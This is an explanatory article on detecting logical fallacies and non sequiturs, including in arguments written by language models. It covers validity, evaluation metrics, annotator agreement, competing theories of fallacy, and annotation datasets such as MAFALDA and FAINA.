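# Detecting Non Sequiturs and Logical Fallacies in Arguments Written by Language Models

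## Validity, fallacies and the measures used to score detection

A non sequitur (Latin for "it does not follow") is a step or conclusion that does not follow from the support given for it. Philosophers have studied non sequiturs and other fallacies since Aristotle. More recently, researchers in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language, have built datasets and programs to find them automatically. Language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, now write arguments, and researchers also use them to check arguments.

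People increasingly rely on model-written arguments when they decide what to believe or do, and other models grade these arguments or build on them. Readers have long treated smooth, orderly human prose as a rough sign that the author put in effort and so probably checked the reasoning. A language model produces such prose whether or not the steps hold, so fluency is no longer much of a sign of care. AI-driven emotional framing also makes people worse at detecting fallacies, according to *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025).

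### Validity and plausibility

An argument consists of a conclusion and one or more premises offered in support of it. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are true, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* points out that an invalid argument can still have a true conclusion, and so can a valid argument with false premises.

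Plausibility is how believable a statement is given what people know about the world, and a reader can judge it without looking at the premises. Four short arguments about whales show that plausibility and validity vary independently.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | All whales are mammals, all mammals breathe air, so all whales breathe air. | All whales are mammals, all mammals live on land, so all whales live on land. |
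| **Invalid** | All whales breathe air, all mammals breathe air, so all whales are mammals. | All whales breathe air, all cats breathe air, so all whales are cats. |

Both valid arguments have the form "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C", which is valid because no choice of A, B and C makes the premises true and the conclusion false. The argument with the false conclusion that whales live on land is valid but unsound, because its second premise is false.

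The argument that whales are mammals because both breathe air is invalid, but a reader can easily miss the fault because every sentence in it is true. Two groups can share a property without one group containing the other. The standard way to expose the fault is to keep the argument's form, change the words, and look for a case with true premises and a false conclusion. Replacing "mammals" with "cats" gives such a case, since whales and cats all breathe air but whales are not cats. Because the same form can lead from true premises to a false conclusion, it cannot guarantee that whales are mammals. Logicians call this fault the undistributed middle. The term "breathes air" has to link the two groups, but neither premise covers everything that breathes air.

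A believable conclusion can therefore distort a judgment of validity. The content effect is the change in accuracy at judging validity caused by the content's plausibility. Psychologists often call this belief bias when it occurs in people. Experimenters measure it by comparing arguments from all four cells of a table like the one above.

Adding the premise that everything that breathes air is a mammal would make the whale argument valid. It would still be unsound, because birds breathe air. Other arguments can be repaired with a true premise. "Juan is a bachelor, so he is not married" seems valid, yet its surface form, "x is F, so x is not G", is not valid in general. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some logicians reply that the argument contains the implicit premise that all bachelors are unmarried. An argument with an unstated premise is called an enthymeme, and people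 disagree about how generously a reader should fill in the gap.

### Inductive strength and the kinds of fallacy

Many good arguments are invalid and are not meant to be valid. They include much scientific reasoning, which a program would wrongly flag if it treated every invalid argument as a fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* (2004) gives the example of a random sample of 3,200 ravens, all of them black. The sample strongly supports the conclusion that all ravens are black, although the next raven could still be white. In another example, 62 percent of a random sample of 400 registered voters favor one candidate, which supports, with a probability of at least 0.95, the conclusion that between 57 and 67 percent of all registered voters do. This degree of support is called inductive strength. Unlike validity, which is all or nothing, strength varies, so someone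 has to decide how much is enough for a given conclusion.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* starts from a working definition of a fallacy as an argument that seems to be better than it is. A formal fallacy, such as the undistributed middle, is invalid because of its logical form. An informal fallacy is a recurring kind of bad argument whose fault lies in content, relevance or context.

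Touché organizes shared tasks, which are public competitions where teams run their systems on the same data. In a sample entry from its *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026), labeled hasty generalization, a commenter dismisses the whole Honda brand because a friend's Civic died at 80,000 miles and the transmission in the commenter's own CR-V failed twice. This argument has much the same form as the one about ravens, since both generalize from a sample to a whole population. They differ in the size of the sample and in how the arguer obtained it, and examining their logical form won't reveal those differences.

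Some fallacies are non sequiturs, but in others the conclusion does follow from the premises. In a stock example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, death is the end of life, the end of life is happiness, and therefore death is happiness. The phrase "the end of life" changes meaning halfway through, so the conclusion does not follow. In begging the question, the conclusion follows trivially because it restates the premise. For example, someone might argue that free speech is good for the state because free expression serves the community. This argument gives anyone who doubts the conclusion no reason to accept it.

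Persuasiveness is how far an argument moves its audience, and it is separate from all of these properties. A class of students may accept the invalid argument that whales are mammals but remain unpersuaded by a valid proof they can't follow.

### Four tasks under one name

"Fallacy detection" can refer to any of four tasks, and a score on one says little about the others.

In the narrowest sense, detection is a yes-or-no judgment on whether an argument is fallacious. Touché makes naming the type of fallacy a separate subtask, in which a system picks one of eight types, such as slippery slope or appeal to tradition, and is scored only on fallacious arguments. A system could do this well without being able to tell good arguments from bad ones. If an argument cites an authority, for example, the system can safely guess "appeal to authority" without checking whether the authority was a proper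 one to cite.

*Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026) argues that existing test sets reward the recognition of argument patterns. The choice of non-fallacious examples matters a good deal here. Touché's organizers chose non-fallacious arguments, such as a legitimate appeal to a real expert, that each resemble a particular fallacy. A detector trained on another dataset wrongly flagged 26.2% of these arguments, compared with 16.3% of the non-fallacious arguments in an ordinary Reddit collection.

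Marking a span means finding the exact words that express the fallacy. Ramponi and Tonelli (2026), in *FadeIT at EVALITA 2026*, describe a competition on detecting fallacies in Italian social media posts. One subtask was to label whole posts, and a harder one was to mark spans. There were 20 fallacy types, which could overlap. One post begins "American study: mutation spreads four times faster". Both expert annotators marked the opening words as an appeal to authority. One then marked the rest of the post as evading the burden of proof, while the other marked only the last few words, as doubt. Exact matching would be harsh for material like this, so the organizers gave partial credit in proportion to how much the spans overlapped. They also gave half credit for a label one level too general in their taxonomy.

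In the last task, the checker has to find the first bad step in a chain of reasoning, such as a worked solution in numbered steps, or report that there is none. Researchers ask for the first bad step because later steps may follow validly from an earlier mistake. Tests of model judges, which are language models that grade text, often take this form.

### Precision, recall and F1

To score a detector, researchers compare its output with gold labels, the answers that the benchmark counts as correct. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are fallacious. Recall is the share of fallacious items that the detector flags. Flagging everything brings recall to 1, and flagging only the most blatant case may do the same for precision, so researchers usually combine the two in the F1 score, their harmonic mean:

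F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A detector with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, whereas the ordinary average of the two is 0.5.

This worked example uses a weak system, the organizers' own language-model baseline for the Touché (2026) detection task. Touché published the following scores for it on the version of the comments rewritten without knowledge of the labels.

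| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallacious | 0.494 | 0.774 | 0.603 |
| Not fallacious | 0.509 | 0.229 | 0.316 |
| Macro average | 0.502 | 0.501 | 0.460 |

These rates imply that the test set held 115 fallacious arguments and 118 others. The baseline correctly flagged 89 of the 115 but also wrongly flagged 91 of the 118. Its F1 for the fallacious class was 0.603, which is lower than the 0.661 a program would get by flagging every argument.

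The macro average guards against this because it is the plain mean of the class scores, here (0.603 + 0.316) / 2 = 0.460, so a poor score on either class lowers it. The program that flags everything would have a macro F1 of only 0.33. A micro average pools all the decisions before computing the score, so frequent classes count more. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) proves that when each item has exactly one label, micro F1 equals accuracy, the share of items labeled correctly. For the baseline that is 116 of 233, or 0.498, no better than tossing a coin. The equality does not hold for the Italian posts, where one post may have several labels or none. With many fallacy types, some of them rare, the two averages can differ considerably for the same system.

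Researchers use the name "macro F1" for two formulas. The more common one averages the F1 scores of the classes, as above. The other averages precision and recall over the classes and then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages, which gives about 0.50 instead of 0.46 for the same baseline. Opitz cites a proof that the two results can differ by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so comparing scores from two papers is of little use unless both use the same formula.

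Precision also depends on how common fallacies are in the test data. Suppose a detector catches 80% of fallacious arguments and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. If 500 of 1,000 arguments are fallacious, it raises 400 correct alarms and 50 false ones, for a precision of 0.89. If only 50 are fallacious, the same detector raises 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, and its precision falls to 0.30. Benchmarks with equal numbers of fallacious and non-fallacious arguments can therefore make a detector look far more trustworthy than it would be on text where fallacies are rare.

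### Agreement between annotators

Gold labels usually come from people, and people disagree about fallacies. The obvious measure of inter-annotator agreement is the percentage of items to which two annotators give the same label, but some of that agreement is due to chance. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, explain that chance agreement varies between studies because it rises when there are fewer categories or when items are distributed unevenly among them. If 95% of items fall in one of two categories, two annotators who label at random in those proportions will agree about 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance.

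Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The numerator is how much the annotators agreed beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have agreed beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and negative values mean less.

Suppose two annotators read the same 100 arguments. Each calls 20 of them fallacious, and they give the same label to 80. They must then have agreed that 10 arguments were fallacious and 70 were not, and each must have called 10 fallacious that the other did not. By chance, both would say "fallacious" with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and both would say "not fallacious" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so expected agreement is 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375.

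In this case, 80% agreement is a little over a third of the way from chance agreement to perfect agreement. If the second annotator had flagged nothing, the two would still have agreed on 80 arguments, but expected agreement would also have been 0.80 and kappa would have been zero.

Other coefficients deal with cases that kappa does not fit. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) recommends matching the measure to the task. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, can be used with any number of annotators and with missing labels, and can count some disagreements as worse than others. Gamma, which is used for spans, finds the best alignment between the segments that different annotators marked, then counts differences in both position and label, with a correction for chance. Raw agreement is especially useless for rare spans. Artstein describes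 a text of over 19,000 tokens (roughly, words) in which only about 200 belonged to the phenomenon that annotators were looking for. Two annotators who each marked a completely different 200 would still agree that 98% of the text was irrelevant.

Computational linguists have often used 0.67 as the threshold for acceptable agreement, well above the 0.375 of the worked example, but James reports that no cutoff is universally accepted and that fixed cutoffs suit subjective tasks poorly. Low agreement may result from careless work or vague instructions, but it may also reflect human label variation, the disagreement that remains when annotators hold different but defensible readings. The organizers of the Italian competition took the latter view of their data, so they kept both experts' labels, scored every system against each set, and averaged the results.

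High agreement between annotators does not prove that their labels are correct. Artstein and Poesio observe that two witnesses can share a prejudice and both be wrong. For example, two annotators who know that whales are mammals might both accept the invalid argument that whales are mammals because they breathe air. They would agree perfectly, but a benchmark built on their labels would penalize a model that caught the error.

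## Theoretical arguments about what makes a fallacy

Annotators who accept the invalid argument about whales could defend their judgment by saying that the arguer took a further premise for granted, and that the conclusion follows once that premise is added. People rarely state every premise they rely on, so it is often unclear from the wording which argument they meant. Philosophers disagree about how much a reader may add, and about what makes the completed argument a fallacy.

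### Unstated premises

In *Can we ever pin one down to a formal fallacy?*, Krabbe gives the example "It's raining, so we won't go out," which is invalid as it stands but becomes valid once a listener assumes the speaker stays in whenever it rains.

Adding a premise can make any argument valid. If P is the stated premises joined with "and", and C is the conclusion, the added premise can be "if P, then C", which together with P guarantees C. Govier (1987), in *The Problem of Missing Premises*, describes a consequence for deductivism, the view that every good argument is valid. If critics must keep adding premises until an argument becomes valid, then all arguments are equally good as inferences, and critics can object only to their premises.

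In the whale argument, moving the fault into a premise makes it disappear altogether. The added premise would be "if all whales breathe air and all mammals breathe air, then all whales are mammals". In elementary logic a conditional is true whenever its "then" part is true, and whales are mammals, so the added premise is true. The repaired argument is therefore valid and has only true premises, which makes it sound. The same repair works for any argument with true premises and a true conclusion, however bad the reasoning, so a reader who fills gaps this freely is only checking whether the statements are true.

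Govier looks for more informative premises to add to Garrett Hardin's argument about population control. Hardin reasons that it would not be shocking to sterilize a woman after her twentieth child, and that the limit can therefore be lowered until the population stops growing too fast. The premise "if the first is permissible, so is the second" only repeats the inference, and anyone who can judge it could have judged the original. The broader premise that whatever is permissible in an extreme case is also permissible in a less extreme but socially important one is easy to attack, but Hardin may never have believed it. Govier also tries to fill the gaps in a short argument about common sense in Voltaire's time without using either kind of premise. She adds five premises and still doubts that they are enough.

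### The principle of charity

Most writers on argument tell readers to be charitable, which means choosing the interpretation that makes the best sense of what someone said. Govier's *A New Approach to Charity* traces the principle to a 1959 article by Neil Wilson on how names refer. Wilson suggested taking a name to refer to whatever makes the largest number of the speaker's statements true. W. V. Quine applied the idea to translation and argued that when a people seem to believe something absurd, the translator should first suspect the translation.

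The principle comes in different strengths. Under the mildest version, readers don't assume in advance that people are irrational. Under a stricter version, a critic may call someone irrational only with an empirically supported account of what that person is doing. Under the strictest version, nobody ever counts as irrational. Govier accepts the first two and rejects the last, which would rule out fallacies by definition. A determined reader can always add a premise, treat an irrelevant sentence as an aside, or weaken the conclusion until the premises support it.

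Her main objection is that a reader who is too charitable stops learning what other people think. She takes an example from Paul Thagard and Richard Nisbett. Hegel wrote that a moving thing is both here and not here at the same moment. He seems to have meant it, so a translator who removes the contradiction misrepresents his view.

Moderate charity still leaves hard cases. Govier imagines someone who says, "I think there's going to be a fall election", and reasons that a fall election would bring a lot of government propaganda in the spring, and there has been a lot this spring. If this is meant as a valid argument, it commits the formal fallacy of affirming the consequent (if A then B, and B, so A). It could also be an inference to the best explanation, which would be reasonable because a coming election would explain the propaganda. The words "I think" are evidence for the second reading,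 but they aren't conclusive. Model judges that supply missing premises before checking an argument also have to choose between such readings.

### Massey's asymmetry

Even when the reader has settled on an interpretation and has nothing to add, proving that the argument is invalid is surprisingly hard. The usual method is to keep the form and change the words, as when "cats" replaced "mammals" in the whale argument. In papers from 1975 and 1981, the philosopher Gerald Massey argued that this method shows only that the form is invalid.

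Botting (2014), in *A good argument that bad arguments are bad*, reconstructs the reasoning. An argument can have many forms, depending on how much of its structure the logician writes down, and it is valid if any of those forms is valid. To show from its forms that it is invalid, a critic would have to rule out every one of them, including forms in systems of logic that nobody has invented yet.

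One of Massey's examples is the obviously valid argument "John took a walk by the river, so John took a walk". A logic that treats whole sentences as units can represent it only as "p, so q", which is an invalid form. Logicians had no valid form for it in standard predicate logic until Donald Davidson proposed reading such sentences as statements about events. The argument then becomes "there was an event that was a walk by John and was by the river, so there was an event that was a walk by John". Anyone who had called the argument invalid because of its earlier translation would have been wrong.

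Massey accepted only one way of showing that an argument is invalid, which is to point out that its premises are in fact true and its conclusion false. This method cannot show that the whale argument is invalid, because its conclusion is true. Since Massey took fallacies to be invalid arguments, he concluded that there was no theory of fallacy.

Krabbe has a good answer to this. Massey had used the following argument:

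- If Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, then Pittsburgh is not.
- Pittsburgh is not the capital of Pennsylvania.
- So Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania.

All three statements are true. But if Philadelphia were the capital, both premises would still be true and the conclusion would be false, so the premises do not guarantee the conclusion. The argument cannot have a valid form that nobody has discovered yet, because a valid form never leads from true premises to a false conclusion in any possible situation. The method requires both sides to agree on what is possible, and Krabbe admits that ideas about this vary with context and over time. A critic of the whale argument might imagine whales that breathe air but are fish. An arguer who thinks that a whale must be a mammal would reject that example.

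Other critics try to weaken the claim about forms. Bowles (1999), in *The Asymmetry Thesis and the Diversity of "Invalid" Argument-Forms*, discusses arguments such as "few logic papers are too long, so this logic paper is too long", whose form itself makes the conclusion improbable given the premise. Apart from odd instances, such as those with self-contradictory premises, every argument of that form is invalid because of its form. Botting concedes that an invalid form does not prove an argument invalid but argues that it is evidence of invalidity. That evidence is strong in the case of "roses are red, so Einstein was a genius", where no other form comes to mind, and weak for arguments with more hidden structure.

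Govier's *Four Reasons There are No Fallacies?* disputes Massey's starting point. Arguments that beg the question can be fallacious even when valid, and good inductive arguments are invalid but not fallacious, so a theory of fallacy needs more than a theory of invalidity. Botting partly agrees, but replies that formal fallacies also exist and that any complete theory must account for them.

Massey's narrower point still holds. If a program translates an argument into a logical language and the result is invalid, the original argument may be valid, because the translation may be wrong.

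### Schemes and critical questions

Informal fallacies raise a different problem, because people rarely mean these arguments to be valid. Charles Hamblin's book *Fallacies* (1970) began the modern debate by attacking logic textbooks. Their accounts of fallacies were so alike that he called them "the standard treatment", which he judged "debased, worn-out and dogmatic" (quoted in lecture notes from McMaster University).

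Hamblin also held that logicians had traditionally defined a fallacy as an argument that seems valid but is not. *The Straw Thing of Fallacy Theory* (Hansen, 2002) found that few of the older books used that definition. But Hamblin's complaint about the quality of the textbooks doesn't depend on that historical claim. According to *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious* (Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci, 2015), most theorists since Hamblin have stopped equating fallacies with invalid arguments and instead study how people use arguments in context.

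Douglas Walton's argumentation schemes are common patterns of reasoning that give a conclusion provisional support. Each scheme comes with critical questions, and a bad answer to one of them can defeat the argument. The scheme for expert opinion is roughly that if an expert in a field asserts something within that field, it is presumably true. This pattern is invalid because experts make mistakes, but without it people would know very little. Its critical questions concern, for example, the expert's field and track record, and whether other experts agree.

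The argument "Dr. Lee says this drug lowers blood pressure, so it does" gives a fair reason to accept the conclusion for now if Lee is a cardiologist with a good record and other cardiologists agree. If Lee is an economist, the argument fails because Lee's expertise is in the wrong field. If Lee is a cardiologist whom most other cardiologists contradict, the expertise is relevant but the argument is still weak. An annotator who sees only the sentence can't tell these three cases apart.

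A bad answer makes the argument weak, but it is less clear when it makes the argument fallacious. Walton thought a fallacy is typically an argument with some merit that the speaker presses too hard, as if it were a much stronger kind of argument. "A cardiologist recommends it, so it's worth considering" and "a cardiologist recommends it, so the matter is closed" rest on the same evidence, but only the second overreaches. Boudry and colleagues find this unhelpful, since too much of anything is bad by definition. Botting adds that nobody has a complete list of schemes, so an argument that fails under one might be a good instance of another that nobody has described, which is the same problem Massey raised.

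### Fallacies as broken rules of discussion

Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed pragma-dialectics, an approach that starts from the purpose of arguing. They describe an ideal "critical discussion" in which two people try to settle a disagreement on its merits, and set out rules for it. In this approach, a fallacy is a move that breaks one of the rules, or in van Eemeren's words one that "prejudices or frustrates efforts to resolve a difference of opinion". Begging the question is therefore a fallacy, even though the conclusion follows from the premises, because it does nothing to settle the disagreement.

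The approach can also distinguish fallacious arguments from merely weak ones. Krabbe imagines Wilma and Bruce choosing between two candidates, Jack and Jill. Wilma prefers Jill because there are so few women on the staff. Bruce can question the figures, ask for more reasons, or answer that Jack is better qualified. In each case, he accepts that Wilma's argument is a legitimate move but may not be enough. He accuses her of a fallacy only if he says that she should not have made the argument at all, for example because it is irrelevant. He then has to show which rule she broke.

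If Wilma makes an argument and Bruce calls it a non sequitur, she can reply that she never claimed the conclusion had to follow. Krabbe would accept that defence, though Wilma might have to add "probably" to her conclusion. An essay has no second speaker to raise such an objection, but pragma-dialecticians treat it as one side of an implicit discussion.

Boudry and colleagues object that many real arguments don't have the purpose the rules assume. Candidates in a televised presidential debate are trying to win votes, and nobody expects them to end up agreeing, so either the rules don't apply to them or most of what they say is fallacious. People also make reasoning mistakes when they are alone and have no discussion to obstruct. For causal arguments, the relevant rule requires the arguer to apply an appropriate scheme correctly, but it leaves open what counts as correct.

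### Argument strength as probability

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford looked for the difference between good and bad arguments in their content. In *A bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006), they matched three traditional fallacies (the argument from ignorance, the circular argument and the slippery slope) with widely accepted arguments of the same structure. They concluded that the structure could not be what made the fallacies bad arguments. *The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) presents a general Bayesian theory in which an argument's strength depends on its content and follows the rules of probability. The theory uses Bayes' theorem to calculate how far new evidence should change a belief.

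An argument from ignorance infers that something is false because nobody has shown it to be true. For example: "No test has found this drug to be toxic, so it is safe." Suppose that the drug initially has a probability of 0.5 of being safe and is otherwise toxic. The test comes back negative for 90% of safe drugs and for 30% of toxic ones. After one negative result, the probability that the drug is safe is

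(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

A second negative result, from an independent test of the same quality, starts from 0.75:

(0.9 × 0.75) / (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25) = 0.675 / 0.75 = 0.9

So two negative tests make this supposed fallacy a fairly strong argument, but the same words can also express a weaker one. With a poor test that misses 80% of toxic drugs, one negative result would raise the probability that the drug is safe only from 0.5 to about 0.53. If only one drug in ten of this kind is safe, a single negative result on the better test raises the probability from 0.1 to just 0.25.

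Boudry and colleagues compare two real arguments from missing evidence. Skeptics doubt "recovered" memories of satanic cults that sacrificed babies because nobody has found physical traces of the cults. This counts heavily against the cults, since they would very probably have left bodies or reports of missing babies. Creationists doubt evolution because of gaps in the fossil record, but fossils form so rarely that there would be gaps even if evolution is true, so the gaps hardly count against it.

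*Argument Content and Argument Source*, by Hahn, Harris and Corner, extends the approach to experts by including the reliability of the source. In Bayesian terms, an expert's statement is good evidence if the expert would be much more likely to make it if it were true than if it were false. Korb's *Bayesian Informal Logic and Fallacy* applies the same principles to a range of traditional fallacies and finds more merit in them than most writers do. Boudry and colleagues summarize Hahn and Oaksford's experiments as showing that people can tell good arguments from bad ones of the same form, and that their judgments are consistent with Bayesian updating.

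The numbers for these calculations are hard to find. The drug example works because it stipulates an error rate for the test, but everyday arguments rarely include one. Two careful readers may also start from different probabilities and so disagree about how much the argument should change their beliefs. The second calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If both laboratories used the same faulty method, the second result might add no evidence.

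An argument can also be faulty even when its premises strongly support its conclusion. Govier gives the example of an argument against indeterminists, who deny that earlier events fix every human action. The arguer says that indeterminists believe human actions are entirely random, shows that this belief conflicts with moral responsibility, and concludes that indeterminists are wrong. The reasoning can be valid, but it attacks a position that indeterminists do not hold, which makes it a straw man fallacy. A reader can detect the fallacy by checking what indeterminists wrote.

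No particular probability marks the point where a weak argument becomes a fallacy. A speaker can correctly call one negative result on a poor test a slight reason to think a drug is safe, but would be seriously mistaken to call it proof. It therefore seems better to compare how much support the arguer claims the evidence gives with how much it actually gives, which is close to what Walton had in mind. Annotators must then judge how much support the arguer is claiming, and speakers are often vague about this.

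### Whether fallacy labels are useful at all

Boudry and colleagues argue that the whole practice of labeling fallacies is a mistake, based on a dilemma they call the Fallacy Fork. If critics define a fallacy strictly, it is clearly bad reasoning, but almost nobody commits it. If they loosen the definition to fit what people really say, they find plenty of examples, but many of those are reasonable.

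Their first case is *post hoc ergo propter hoc* ("after this, therefore because of this"). Hardly anyone believes that one event caused another merely because it came first, but people do treat the order as one reason to think it probably did. Whether this is sensible depends on background knowledge. Someone who feels sick a few hours after eating a wild mushroom can sensibly blame the mushroom, because mushrooms can be poisonous. It isn't sensible to credit a homeopathic pill for recovering from a cold three days after taking it, because colds go away by themselves and homeopathic pills have no plausible way of working.

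They make the same case about *ad hominem* arguments, which bring up facts about the person making a claim. It is reasonable to read a drug study more carefully because the manufacturer paid for it, but silly to say that the study must therefore be wrong. They add that an undisguised fallacy would fool very few people. The fallacies that spread resemble good arguments, and attempts to define them fail because of this resemblance.

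*Why Fallacies Don't Exist (except in textbooks)* (Boudry, 2026) restates the case for general readers. In a passage that The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes, Boudry says he looked for clear fallacies in real life and mostly found none. He suggests that students assigned to find fallacies will stretch the definitions until they have some. Paid annotators who must find examples for a list of fallacy types may well do the same.

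Several people have defended the fallacy labels. Some critics of the 2015 paper answered that fallacies are everywhere, particularly in online comments, and Boudry complained that they didn't quote any. But Govier had reprinted a good example decades earlier, in reply to a similar argument by the philosopher Maurice Finocchiaro. It is a chain letter that tells readers to send out twenty copies within 96 hours. According to the letter, one man who did so won two million dollars in a lottery, and a woman who didn't died nine days later. The letter gives no other evidence that obeying it brings good luck or that ignoring it brings bad luck, so Govier sees no plausible way to read it that avoids the *post hoc* fallacy. The stories would be weak evidence even for someone who believed in curses, because whoever wrote the letter could leave out everyone who threw it away and was fine.

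A defender can also accept that there is no sharp line between good and bad arguments and still distinguish them. Govier notes in her work on charity that small differences of degree can add up to a large one, as when a person gains an ounce a day. Boudry and colleagues reason the same way when they keep the term "pseudoscience" despite its blurred boundary, because astrology and homeopathy are clear examples. Their case against fallacy labels thus depends on clear examples of fallacies being rare. They support this with well-chosen cases but don't count how often clear examples occur, and one chain letter can't show that they are common either.

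They still use what theorists have learned about fallacies. When someone brings up an opponent's character, they suggest asking how it bears on the claim. The answer may supply a good reason or show that there isn't one. This is very close to asking one of Walton's critical questions, except that they would not use the label.

### What an annotator would record

Annotators following these accounts would record different things about the same argument. The table shows what they would record for "No test has found this drug to be toxic, so it is safe", using the figures from the example above.

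| Account | What to record | Entry for the drug argument |
|---|---|---|
| Formal logic | The form, and whether it is valid | "Nobody has shown A, so not A": an invalid form |
| Unstated premises | The premise that would complete the argument | "If the drug were toxic, a test would have found it" |
| Walton | The critical question that the argument fails, if any | Were the tests good enough to find toxicity? |
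| Pragma-dialectics | The rule that the speaker broke, if any | None visible without the rest of the discussion |
| Hahn and Oaksford | The strength of the support | From 0.5 to 0.9 after two independent negative tests |

Two annotators who know the same facts about the drug could therefore give opposite labels. One calls the argument fallacious because its form is invalid, while the other accepts it because two decent tests are good evidence. If the only labels are "fallacious" and "not fallacious", their disagreement will look like carelessness. With the missing premise written down, they could see that they agree about the tests but disagree about whether the argument has to be valid.

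## Annotation studies and disagreement over fallacy labels

Projects that build fallacy datasets usually give annotators a list of fallacy types with definitions and ask them to mark the ones they find in real texts. They rarely ask annotators to choose a theory of fallacy first. Some projects hire crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay, and others train a few experts. When annotators disagree, most projects take a vote or let them discuss until they agree, and then publish one gold label per item.

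Agreement before that last step is usually moderate. Helwe, Calamai and colleagues (2023), in *MAFALDA*, collected the figures that earlier projects had reported.

| Material | What annotators had to do | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit debates | Recognize ad hominem attacks | Kappa 0.79 |
| Reddit discussions | Check a comment for one given type at a time | Kappa 0.515 (0.38 to 0.64 by type) |
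| US political debates | Label a subset of fallacy types | Alpha 0.46 to 0.60 |
| News articles | Mark spans and choose among 18 propaganda techniques | Gamma 0.26, then 0.60 after reconciliation |

These coefficients are on different scales, so 0.60 in one row does not mean the same as 0.60 in another. Their order still makes sense, because annotators did best when they only had to recognize one kind of attack and worst when they had to choose both which words to mark and which label to give them. The second figure for the news articles comes from annotators who had already resolved their disagreements, so it is a poor guide to how well two people would agree if they labeled a new article independently.

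Helwe and colleagues think that some of this disagreement is legitimate. Suppose someone argues that a candidate won the last New Hampshire primary and will therefore win the next one. Two annotators could reasonably label this argument differently. One might call it false causality, because the first win does not cause the second. The other might reply that the first win does help, because a past winner is better known, and call the argument causal oversimplification, because it ignores everything else that decides an election.

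Annotators also read different things into the same words. In "Are you for America? Vote for me", some readers infer "or you must be against America", which would make it a false dilemma, and others do not. Background knowledge also affects how they label an argument. "Use disinfectants or you will get Covid-19!" is a sensible warning to someone who thinks the virus spreads on surfaces, but an appeal to fear to someone who has read that it doesn't.

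### Allowing several correct labels

MAFALDA combines four public datasets, which cover Reddit discussions, news articles, US political debates, and a mixture of quiz examples and climate news. Each had its own list of fallacies. Helwe and colleagues matched types with different names but the same definition, and merged near-duplicates such as begging the question and circular reasoning. They dropped labels that seemed too vague, such as red herring, and labels that do not describe arguments, such as slogans. This left 23 types, grouped into fallacies of logic, emotion and credibility.

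They then threw out the old labels and annotated 200 of the texts from scratch, which took 130 person-hours. The original dataset's crowd workers had checked each text for only one type of fallacy, so some Reddit texts labeled as free of fallacies did contain one.

The new gold standard pairs each fallacious span with a set of labels, and a system gets credit for any label in the set. The set may include "no fallacy", which makes marking the span optional. If a span contains two separate fallacies, the gold standard lists it twice and a system has to find both. Of the 203 spans, 65 have at least two alternative labels, and 14 have "no fallacy" in their set.

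To compute precision, the scoring program matches each span the system marked with the gold span that fits it best. The fit is the share of the system's span that lies inside the gold span, or zero if the system's label is not in the gold set. Precision is the average of these fits. To compute recall, the program looks for a system span with an acceptable label for each gold span that is not optional, measures how much of the gold span it covers, and averages the results.

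A four-sentence post reads, "My favorite candidate won the last New Hampshire primary. Therefore, he will win the next one too. Are you for America? Vote for him." The gold standard allows either false causality or causal oversimplification for the first two sentences, and either false dilemma or no fallacy for the last two. A system labels the second sentence false causality and the last two ad populum, an appeal to popularity.

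- Precision: the first mark lies wholly inside a gold span and has an acceptable label, so it scores 1. The second has an unacceptable label and scores 0. The average is 0.5.
- Recall: only the opening span is compulsory. The system covered one of its two sentences, or half of it if they are equally long, so recall is 0.5.
- F1: 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5.

If the system had not flagged the last two sentences, its precision would have been 1 and its F1 0.67. The original output would have scored zero on every metric if the annotators had accepted only causal oversimplification as the label for the opening.

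Helwe and colleagues tested 13 models in 2023. GPT-3.5 did best, with an F1 of 0.627 for deciding whether text was fallacious and 0.138 for naming the type of fallacy. Those models are long obsolete, and the human scores will stay useful for longer. Four volunteers annotated 20 of the texts, which took some of them up to four hours. They averaged 0.749 for detecting fallacies but only 0.186 for naming the type, while GPT-3.5 scored 0.338 and 0.034 on the same 20 texts. Each volunteer gave a different label to one sentence about gun regulation that the gold standard counts as not fallacious.

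Helwe and colleagues also scored the volunteers against one another, using each person's labels in turn as the gold standard. The averages for naming the type ran from 0.093 to 0.144, all below the 0.186 that volunteers averaged against the researchers' own labels, and the researchers took this as evidence that their labels were better. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a gold standard that accepts several answers is easier to match than one volunteer's labels. The scheme also relies on the annotators to think of every defensible answer. The five annotators were all computer scientists and discussed each fallacious span together, so they may well have thought alike.

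### Where a fallacy begins and ends

MAFALDA uses whole sentences as its smallest units because people find it even harder to agree on exact words. *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli, 2025) presents FAINA, a dataset in which two experts marked the exact words containing fallacies of 20 types in 1,440 Twitter posts. The posts date from 2019 to 2022 and cover migration, climate change and public health. FAINA later became the basis of the Italian FadeIT competition.

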